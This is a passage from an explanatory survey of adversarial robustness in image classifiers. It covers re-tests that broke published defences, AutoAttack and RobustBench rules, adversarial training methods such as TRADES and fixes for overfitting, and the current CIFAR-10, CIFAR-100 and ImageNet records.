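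Researchers have also misread these signs. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined combined many networks through an error-correcting code. The paper proposing it reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, and presented the decline in accuracy with increasing budget as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients. But an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, because every pixel value is within 0.5 of the middle of the scale. A classifier gives that grey image a single label, which is correct for about a tenth of the images in a ten-class test set. No defence can therefore have a true robust accuracy much above 10% at this budget.

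The absence of warning signs is weaker evidence than their presence. Athalye and colleagues say that their list may not cover every case. The networks trained to disagree had no built-in reason to mask gradients, and they looked robust only because the attacks used to test them stopped too early.

### Thirteen more defences

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no defence papers included one in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They attacked 13 defences from recent conferences, most of which had already faced adaptive attacks, and found that all 13 were less robust than claimed.

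For the defences with directly comparable accuracy figures, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Defence | Earlier figure | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Networks trained to disagree | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
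| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Detectors beside a classifier | 30% | 11% |
| Detectors used as the classifier | 55% | 37% |

The budget was about 8/255 in ℓ∞, except for the networks trained to disagree, where it was 0.01. EMPIR, which takes a vote among networks that store numbers at different precisions, does not fit in the table because its two tests used different budgets. The EMPIR paper reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, and the new attack left 1.5% at 0.031, less than a third of that budget.

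k-winners-take-all keeps the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input alter which values survive, so the scores jump about. Its designers intended this, hoping to make gradients useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around each image, which smoothed out the jumps, and almost nothing of the claimed robustness remained.

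Mixup inference blends the input with other images and averages the network's answers. The adaptive attack in its original evaluation averaged several perturbations, each from an attack that hadn't worked. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the blending. ME-Net, another purifier, drops random pixels and reconstructs the image. The re-test found that its underlying network had some robustness of its own, keeping at least 10% accuracy under attack even without the purifier, which an ordinarily trained network would not.

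The pair of detector defences is the most instructive, because Tramèr and colleagues thought its authors had "done everything right" and at first expected the pair to survive. Both defences train one detector per class to recognise genuine members of it. In the version with a separate classifier, an attack only needs to fool the detector for the class that the classifier chooses. The original attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors, which wasted part of its small perturbation budget. The new attack targeted one wrong class at a time.

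Not all 13 defences came with an accuracy figure. One rejected images whose scores changed too much when it added random noise, and was reported to catch 71.4% of adversarial examples. PGD tends to produce examples with abnormally high confidence, which are easy to spot. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for perturbations that gave an image the same scores as an ordinary image of another class, while allowing for the noise. The detector caught none of the resulting examples. Another defence, for speech recognition, raised the median size of a successful adversarial change from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

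A defence against ℓ0 attacks on MNIST compressed each image and rebuilt it before classification. The paper proposing it claimed over 75% accuracy after changes to 55 pixels, but earlier work had found that changing 25 pixels could be enough to make people read a different digit. The paper's evaluation tested whether compression repaired adversarial examples created for the network alone. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the network and the compression together, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

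Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the original evaluations failed because of poor method. The tools for all of the successful attacks already existed, and these attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Researchers often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it. Tramèr and colleagues also suggest that papers on broken defences had usually shown only the final attack, so readers didn't learn how it had been found.

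Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that all 13 failed does not give a failure rate for the whole field. They also say that some of the techniques may still help in another form. However, they reported every defence they had selected, and the original authors accepted that the attacks worked in all but one case, where nobody replied.

Several of these defences lowered robust accuracy when added to adversarial training. The type of network used for ME-Net reached over 40% robust accuracy with adversarial training alone, but only 32% with ME-Net added. Thermometer encoding had similarly reduced robust accuracy from about 50% to 30%. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the attack used to create its training images. If the defence weakens that attack during training, the network sees only weak attacks and does not learn to resist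 stronger ones.

### AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. A month later, Croce and Hein (2020) published a fully automatic test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four attacks with the same settings for every model, so a researcher can't weaken it by choosing a bad step size or too few steps.

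Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, which most networks are trained to minimise. The gradient of this loss almost vanishes when a network is very confident. Suppose the scores for three classes are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The network gives that class a probability of about 87%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying the scores by 100 changes none of the predicted labels, but it reduces the probability of a wrong answer to about 10⁻⁸⁷. A computer working at ordinary precision rounds this to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too.

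This happened with one of the 13 defences, which replaced the usual training loss and produced networks with a top score near 0 and other scores near −200. Dividing the scores by a constant should not affect a sound attack, but here it lowered accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. An attack with a better-suited loss lowered it to below 0.5%.

AutoAttack's second version of PGD therefore climbs a different quantity, the difference of logits ratio (logits are the raw scores):

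DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other the highest score among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ the highest and third-highest scores overall. For scores of 5, 3 and 1 this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. For 500, 300 and 100 it is also −0.5, since the factor of 100 cancels. A positive value means that the attack has succeeded.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. The last, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that uses the model's scores but no gradients, so gradient masking alone doesn't stop it. AutoAttack runs the four in sequence, each on the images the previous ones failed to break. Croce and Hein explain that some classifiers defeat one or another of the attacks almost completely, but in their tests at least one attack always worked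 well. Even attacks with similar overall success rates often break different images.

They then re-tested published defences. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) summarises the results for the 49 deterministic defences, which always give the same answer to the same image. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all cases but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. An automatic test could therefore expose many inflated claims, although it could not fully replace adaptive attacks.

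### The rules of RobustBench

RobustBench's organisers run AutoAttack on the entries themselves instead of trusting submitted scores. They accept only the kinds of model on which they expect it to work. Croce and colleagues set three restrictions:

- The model's gradients with respect to the input must not be zero in general. This excludes defences that round or otherwise quantise the input.
- The model must be deterministic. Otherwise its answer may vary from one run to the next, and even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
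- The model must not run an optimisation loop while classifying an image, because computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or very expensive.

These match the three kinds of masked gradient that Athalye and colleagues found. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard. Randomness, for example, can be useful, and some methods for proving robustness depend on it. The group would still rather have reliable scores for some defences than doubtful scores for all, but promises to relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded defences. The leaderboard is therefore of little use for judging purification, since many purifiers use randomness or an optimisation loop.

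Testing has shown that some published defences provide almost no robustness. RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attack had 99 entries in April 2026. They included a defence from ICCV 2019, a major computer-vision conference, with a robust accuracy of 0.28%, and one from ICLR 2020 with 0.26%, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary undefended network.

### When AutoAttack is wrong

RobustBench publishes two figures for each entry, the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that anyone has obtained with any valid attack. Usually they are the same or nearly so. For a few defences they are far apart. Some of these build on a network that has its own place on the leaderboard, which allows a further comparison:

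| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Underlying network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse, larger network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |

The first defence adds a neural ODE, a component that transforms its input by following a differential equation, to an adversarially trained network. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to improve that network's accuracy by almost five points. But adversarial examples made for the underlying network, combined with AutoAttack, reduced the defended network's accuracy to 64.20%, more than two points below the underlying network's. Examples transferred from another model had succeeded where white-box attacks had failed, which is one of the warning signs from 2018.

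MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features around their average. The better attack combined AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with BPDA, the 2018 technique for getting past a step with no useful gradient. Again the apparent gain disappeared for both networks. This removes the evidence that MeanSparse or the neural ODE helps, but it doesn't prove that either makes a network less robust, because every figure in the table is an upper bound and the underlying networks may not have been attacked as hard.

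For k-winners-take-all, the better attack consisted mainly of running Square Attack 30 times from different starts. The 7.40% is for a different network from the one Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0.16%, and it may still be too high. This defence also shows a gap in the rules, because it meets the first restriction by having non-zero gradients, even though they are valid only over tiny distances and are almost useless to an attacker.

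AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable. The leaderboard shows this flag for the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all defences, but not for the two MeanSparse entries, so a missing flag does not guarantee a reliable result.

The standard test, AutoAttack, seems much more trustworthy for ordinary adversarially trained networks. In three papers, one research group also tested its own networks with an attack that targets each wrong class in turn. This typically lowered the score by a few hundredths of a percentage point, from 66.58% to 66.56% in one case. The network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on the leaderboard, only slightly below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018. There is more reason to doubt an AutoAttack score when the defence adds a component that an attacker must differentiate through, and most of all when that component is the only reason for the improvement.

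### Measuring a whole curve

AutoAttack also tests only one budget at a time, and a model that leads at 8/255 may not lead at 4/255 or 12/255. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring robust accuracy at all budgets together. It uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change to each image that causes an error. Robust accuracy at budget ε is at most the share of images for which the smallest change found is larger than ε, so the sizes of these changes give an upper bound on the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget.

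No single attack finds the smallest change for every image, so Scionis and colleagues combined several. They built the combinations step by step, each time spending more computation on whichever attack brought the largest improvement for its cost. They chose the combinations using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, with a separate combination for each norm. At the usual single budgets, where AutoAttack has the advantage of having been designed for the task, the largest version compared with it as follows:

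| Norm | Models on which it did at least as well | Average accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The ℓ2 result is less serious for AutoAttack than it looks, because the new attacks improve on it mostly for models facing a norm they were not trained for. For one ImageNet model, they lowered the estimated accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. None of the 13 test models had been trained specifically against ℓ2 attacks. Four of the other 17 had been, and on those the two methods agreed to within 0.1 points. Scores in ℓ∞, the most studied case, would hardly change.

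The choice of budget affected the rankings more. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten different budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under ℓ∞. They propose ranking models by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area under the curve of an imaginary model that matches the best real model on each image. This avoids choosing a budget, but the score depends on which other models are compared.

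Comparing curves can also save computation. Running more attacks can only lower a defence's curve, so if a quick test already puts a new defence's curve below the thoroughly tested curve of an older one, the new defence is less robust and doesn't need the full test.

All the attacks in the combinations use gradients and full access to the model. Scionis and colleagues warn that these attacks do not accurately measure the robustness of defences that mask their gradients, so researchers still need to test such defences with black-box attacks or attacks designed for the particular defence.

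## How does adversarial training make a classifier more robust?

Adversarial training changes the images a network learns from, whereas most of the broken defences added something to the network to obstruct attacks. At each training step, an attack alters the training images to fool the network in its current state, and the network then learns to label the altered images correctly.

### The min-max objective

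Mądry and colleagues express the goal as a single formula, which asks for the weights θ that make the robust risk as small as possible:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work around 1940. The formula is not specific to any one attack. If the worst-case loss for an image is close to zero, no change within the budget can fool the network on that image, however the attacker looks for it.

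Nobody can solve either half exactly, so training alternates between rough solutions to the two. One step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image from a random starting point in its ball.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

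Each weight update makes the attacked images out of date, so the next training step generates new ones. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0–255 pixel scale. They attacked each image from only one starting point per training step because the image gets a new starting point the next time it comes up.

Step 4 holds δ fixed when updating the weights, even though changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this. When δ is already at the maximum, a slight shift in δ hardly changes the loss, so the gradient computed with δ fixed is the gradient of the maximum loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but the loss of a real network has kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on the observation that the loss on attacked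 images fell steadily during training.

They also checked whether PGD was finding good maxima by running it from 100,000 random starting points for five images from each dataset. The maxima it reached were far apart in the ball, but their loss values were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture roughly held for their own CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy was 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD and is 44.04% on RobustBench. It fails badly for networks that mask their gradients.

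### What the network learns to ignore

For a linear classifier, an ℓ∞ attacker lowers the score of the correct class by exactly ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training is therefore equivalent to ordinary training with that penalty subtracted from the correct-class score of every example. Each weight wᵢ adds ε|wᵢ| to the penalty.

Suppose a pixel's value averages 0.02 above the midpoint in pictures of frogs and 0.02 below it in pictures of trucks. A weight of 1 on that pixel adds 0.02 to the average score of the correct class, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can subtract 0.031. If pixels vary independently, adversarial training therefore shrinks the weight to zero. A pixel whose average differs from the midpoint by 0.10 still adds a net 0.069, so the classifier keeps it. Ordinary training would use both pixels, because many weakly informative pixels can together be very informative.

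No such formula exists for deep networks, but Mądry and colleagues describe a similar picture. A robust classifier has to separate whole balls around the data points rather than just the points themselves, which takes a more complicated boundary and therefore a larger network. In their experiments, some very small MNIST networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image, although the same networks learned well from unaltered digits.

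On CIFAR-10, making the adversarially trained network ten times wider raised its clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and its accuracy under PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%. The wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy when trained on unaltered images, so adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by about eight points. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. Its accuracy fell sharply just beyond 0.3, the budget used in training.

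### What a training step costs

An ordinary training step needs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. Each PGD step adds another of each, so a ten-step attack brings the total to eleven pairs of passes. The true ratio of training times is somewhat lower because the attack needs no weight gradients. A backward pass for training computes gradients for both the layers' values and the weights, and takes about twice as long as a forward pass. A backward pass for the attack takes about half that time. If a forward pass takes one unit of time, an ordinary step takes 3 units and an adversarial one takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23, or nearly eight times as long. In practice, the multiple is between about eight and eleven, depending on how well the code avoids unnecessary computation. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, describes it as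 an order of magnitude.

Replacing PGD with FGSM would reduce the computation to about twice that of standard training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, and it labelled 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but 0% of PGD images. It was also more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them and infer the correct label from them, an effect called label leaking. The problem is milder with small perturbation budgets, because the loss is then nearly linear across the ball and FGSM finds almost the same points as PGD.

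### TRADES

The min-max objective trains only on attacked images, which leaves no direct way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the fact that a classifier can fail on an image in two ways. Either it mislabels the unaltered image, or it labels the image correctly but errs somewhere else in the ball. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

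loss = CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the set of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, CE is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The second term penalises any change in the network's output within the ball. It doesn't use the label, so it penalises such changes even when the network misclassifies the clean image.

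Suppose two networks each sort images into two classes. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 at the worst point of the ball. The second gives it 0.7 on the clean image and also 0.6 at the worst point.

| | CE | KL | Loss with β = 1 | Loss with β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network (0.9, then 0.6) | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.332 | 1.463 |
| Second network (0.7, then 0.6) | 0.357 | 0.022 | 0.378 | 0.486 |

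With β = 1 the confident network has the lower loss, and with β = 6 the steady one does. Raising β therefore makes the network more stable but less confident on clean images, some of which it then misclassifies. If β were extremely large, the loss would be lowest for a network that gave every image the same output. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%.

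### Robust overfitting

Mądry and colleagues trained a narrow and a wide network on CIFAR-10. The wide network reached a loss of about 0.02 on attacked training images, compared with 1.11 for the narrow one. It still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images, so it had mostly memorised its training set.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured robust accuracy across training epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. It then declined, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting and found it on several datasets, for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. It surprised people because ordinary image classifiers can usually train for a long time without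 their test accuracy getting worse.

Early stopping is a simple remedy for this overfitting. Some images are set aside and attacked after each epoch, and the weights that do best on them are kept. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the gains of almost all the newer methods, including TRADES. Rice and colleagues also tried other standard remedies for overfitting, but none of them, used alone, did much better than early stopping. Comparing a new method's best weights with another method's final weights is therefore likely to credit the new method with a gain that comes from early stopping.

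Later methods try to prevent the decline. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), from 2020, shifts the weights slightly in a direction that increases the loss before computing each update, which trains the network to stay robust when its weights change. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) blends weights from different points in training and reports little difference between the best and final weights for a small network, ResNet-18. The method's accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.40 to 2.17 percentage points above the best of four older methods, depending on the dataset.

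### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to the faster FGSM version of adversarial training, but started FGSM from a random point in the ball instead of from the image. After six minutes of training, their CIFAR-10 network had 45% accuracy under PGD. They also found that robustness to PGD could vanish within an epoch or so while accuracy on FGSM images stayed high, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. They therefore tested the network against PGD on a few training images during training, and stopped when its accuracy collapsed.

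Pan examined the collapse much more closely, in FGSM training without these precautions. Accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between the last healthy set of weights and the next one,

- accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%;
- clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%;
- the cosine between the FGSM direction and the PGD direction, which is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

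After that, the training attack no longer finds images that fool the network. The network is in effect learning from clean images, which explains why its clean accuracy improves. It has also learned to mask its gradients, which a weak test won't detect. When the network was tested with three steps of PGD, its apparent robustness rose to 86%.

The training loss does nothing to reverse the collapse. Pan kept a running average of the weights, updated after each batch:

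average ← 0.9995 × average + 0.0005 × current weights

This average of the weights mostly reflects the last couple of thousand batches, and it kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. Pan then measured training loss and robustness along a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights. The loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69–77%. Gradient descent follows the training loss, so the drop in robustness does not itself push the weights back towards the average.

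Pan resets the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops by more than a set amount. The reset is added to a single-step method that, somewhat like TRADES, penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Half of that method's runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. The resulting ResNet-18 has 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, averaged over four runs. On CIFAR-100 it reaches 27.15%, which is 0.25 points above a multi-step method that needs about twice as much computation. The reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the weights drift steadily in one direction and the average eventually follows them.

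*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) traced the collapse to training images whose single-step perturbations fail to mislead the network. Training on these abnormal examples distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them. Suppressing them prevented the collapse. This seems compatible with Pan's account, since such failures would be expected once FGSM points in the wrong direction. Lin also argues that in ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting alike, the network over-memorises particular training patterns.

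### Better losses have not gained much

The AutoAttack scores of small networks trained without extra images suggest how much changes to the training method alone have improved robustness. The three results below are for ResNet-18 or a close variant, at the usual ℓ∞ budget. The first two are baselines in *Robust Alignment* (2026). SOVR changes the loss.

| Method | Year | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
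| AWP | 2020 | 50.09% | 25.16% |
| SOVR | 2023 | 49.40% | 24.30% |
| Pan's single-step method | 2026 | 50.45% | 27.15% |

The training recipes differ, so a gap of half a point is not meaningful. But six years of work on this small network seem to have produced almost no improvement on CIFAR-10 and only about two points on CIFAR-100. Pan's method does at least need much less computation than the multi-step ones.

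Some recent papers aim instead for a better balance of clean and robust accuracy. *Robust Alignment* ranks methods by the average of the two and reports a higher average than nine earlier methods on CIFAR-100. This measure can rank a less robust method higher because its clean accuracy is better. On CIFAR-10, SOVR's average is 65.65 and AWP's is 65.60, although AWP is more robust.

### More images

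Robust overfitting suggests that the training set is too small, and adding images has raised robust accuracy far more than new loss functions have. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) took 500,000 unlabelled photographs from a large collection of small web images. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label the new photographs, and then ran adversarial training on both sets together. Robust accuracy was more than five percentage points above the previous best.

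That gain might have come partly from other differences between the methods, so Carmon and colleagues' experiment on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, is better evidence. SVHN comes with a large set of additional labelled images. They replaced these labels with guesses and gained 4 to 10 points of robust accuracy, depending on the test. Using the true labels gained at most about one point more. So the extra images help mainly by adding places where the network's answer must stay stable, which the second term of TRADES can enforce without labels.

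The extra images can be synthetic. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) used generative models trained only on the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Surprisingly, this works even though a generator cannot add information that its training set lacks. It can still supply plausible images between and around the real ones, and a network trained on a new image nearly every time has much less opportunity to memorise.

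Several groups trained the same architecture, a very wide network called WideResNet-70-16, on different sets of images:

| Added to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Source | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 60.07% |
| 1 million generated images | Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated images | Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 66.10% |
| 500,000 real photographs | Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 66.56% |
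| 50 million images from a better generator | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 70.69% |

The three results from Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues' work on data augmentation are the closest to a controlled comparison, because one group used nearly the same recipe for all three. A million generated images gave about two thirds of the gain that half a million photographs did. The other two rows differ in the images used and in other ways, such as the length of training.

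Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, generated training images with a newer diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. To isolate the effect of image quality, they trained the same network on images of varying quality from the same generator. Better images gave higher robust accuracy. Generated images also reduced robust overfitting, as one would expect if a shortage of data caused it.

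### Averaging, width and smoother activations

Weight averaging requires almost no extra computation. Pan's comparison is unusually clean because the current weights and their average come from the same run at the same moment. However, that run was collapsing, and the benefit is much smaller in a run that doesn't collapse. Averaging also makes other techniques work. Rebuffi and colleagues found that CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, clearly improved robustness when they averaged the weights. Earlier attempts to improve adversarial training with such augmentation had mostly given disappointing results.

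Widening the network also helps, although it did little for robust accuracy in the 2017 comparison, probably because there was too little data. The wide network was already close to memorising its attacked training images. It therefore makes sense to combine wider networks with more images, as the best models on RobustBench do.

The activation function is the non-linear function that a network applies to the values in each layer. The usual one, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Both the attack and the weight update rely on gradients, and near this jump the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a small step. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) replaced ReLU with smooth functions of similar shape. On ImageNet, this raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 33.0% to 42.3% and its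 clean accuracy by 0.9 points, without extra computation. The paper measured robustness with PGD, so the figures might be lower under AutoAttack, but there is little reason to suspect gradient masking because smoothing makes gradients more useful to an attacker.

Other work changes the activations in a trained or partly trained network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) introduces A3, a plug-in that strengthens some activations and weakens others. A3 had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the plug-ins compared under all three training methods tried, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. Like MeanSparse, A3 is an added component, so its score still needs to be confirmed with an adaptive attack. MeanSparse's apparent gain vanished under such an attack on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench.

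### Can AI systems find better training methods?

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can invent machine-learning methods, and one of its 140 tasks is ℓ∞ adversarial training. The agent may rewrite the training procedure, and the benchmark measures the result on four network-dataset pairs covering MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The agent sees the code for all the human baselines, which are ordinary training, PGD training, TRADES, a variant called MART, and TRADES with AWP. It has at most 20 actions and three test runs, and it cannot search the web.

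On the benchmark's scale, the worst baseline on each measure scores 0 and the best scores 50. The main results are averaged over whole research areas, and this task belongs to a group of eight tasks that also covers attacks, privacy and poisoned training data. The best human methods average 45.6 in that group, short of 50 because different baselines win in different settings. GPT-5.4 came closest with 39.4, and the other four agents scored between 26.2 and 33.5.

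No agent therefore matched the human baselines across the group, but an average over eight tasks doesn't show whether any agent found a better form of adversarial training. Lyu and colleagues tested newer models only on a smaller set of tasks that doesn't include adversarial training. Progress on this task is also hard because the rules forbid a bigger network or longer training. The agent can only improve the training method on small networks, where human researchers have gained very little since 2020.

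## How robust are the best classifiers today?

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained it for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It labels 93.68% of the unaltered test images correctly, so AutoAttack turns a right answer into a wrong one on about 20% of test images.

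### Seven years of CIFAR-10 records

Most of the networks that raised the record have already come up as examples of training methods. The exception is the 2020 one, from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020). RobustBench gives these figures:

| Network | Year | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
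|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 2019 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 2019 | 500,000 photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal, Qin and colleagues | 2020 | photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues | 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
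| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The TRADES score is for a budget of 0.031, slightly less than 8/255, so it may be a little higher than it would be at 8/255. The table also leaves out some smaller improvements, such as those to 66.56% in 2021 and 71.07% later in 2023.

Robust accuracy rose by 15.5 points between 2017 and 2019, and by 14.2 points in the five years after that. The top 37 entries on the leaderboard all used extra images, real or generated. The best entry without extra images, *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024), scores 58.09%, lower than Carmon and colleagues' score from 2019.

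The networks also grew, but about 8 of the 14 points gained since 2019 did not need a larger network. Carmon and colleagues used a fairly modest one, WideResNet-28-10. The best score for the same architecture is now 67.73%, from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024), which used 20 million generated images.

Accuracy on unaltered images, or clean accuracy, has nearly recovered. Mądry and colleagues' network was 7.6 points less accurate than the ordinary network in the table, and the current leader is only 1.1 points less accurate. This comparison understates the leader's loss of accuracy, because the ordinary network is smaller and trained on far fewer images. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to 100%.

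The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024. Nobody may have beaten 73.71% since then, or those who have may not have submitted their networks. The second explanation is plausible because one of the ImageNet records below is missing from a RobustBench list.

### ℓ2 attacks and CIFAR-100

Wang, Pang and colleagues hold the records for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attack and for CIFAR-100. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, by a different group (Wang, Li and colleagues), reported the highest ImageNet score here. The last column of the table gives the share of correctly classified images that the network gets wrong under attack.

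| Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 15% |

The ℓ2 score is high mainly because the ℓ2 budget is small. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 change of 0.5 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image can change each pixel value by only 2.3/255, compared with 8/255 under the ℓ∞ budget. Concentrating the change on a few pixels evidently does not make up the difference, since Wang, Pang and colleagues' ℓ2 network scores 14 points higher than their ℓ∞ network, which has the same architecture. Gowal, Qin and colleagues had already reached an ℓ2 score of 80.53% in 2020, so progress has been slower than the current score suggests.

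CIFAR-100 is much harder. It has 100 classes with only 500 training images each, and an attack succeeds if it produces any of the 99 wrong labels. An adversarially trained network from 2020 scored 18.95%, and the record has been 42.66% since 2023. The RobustBench figure for that record comes from MALT, a newer attack that lowered AutoAttack's result by 0.01 points.

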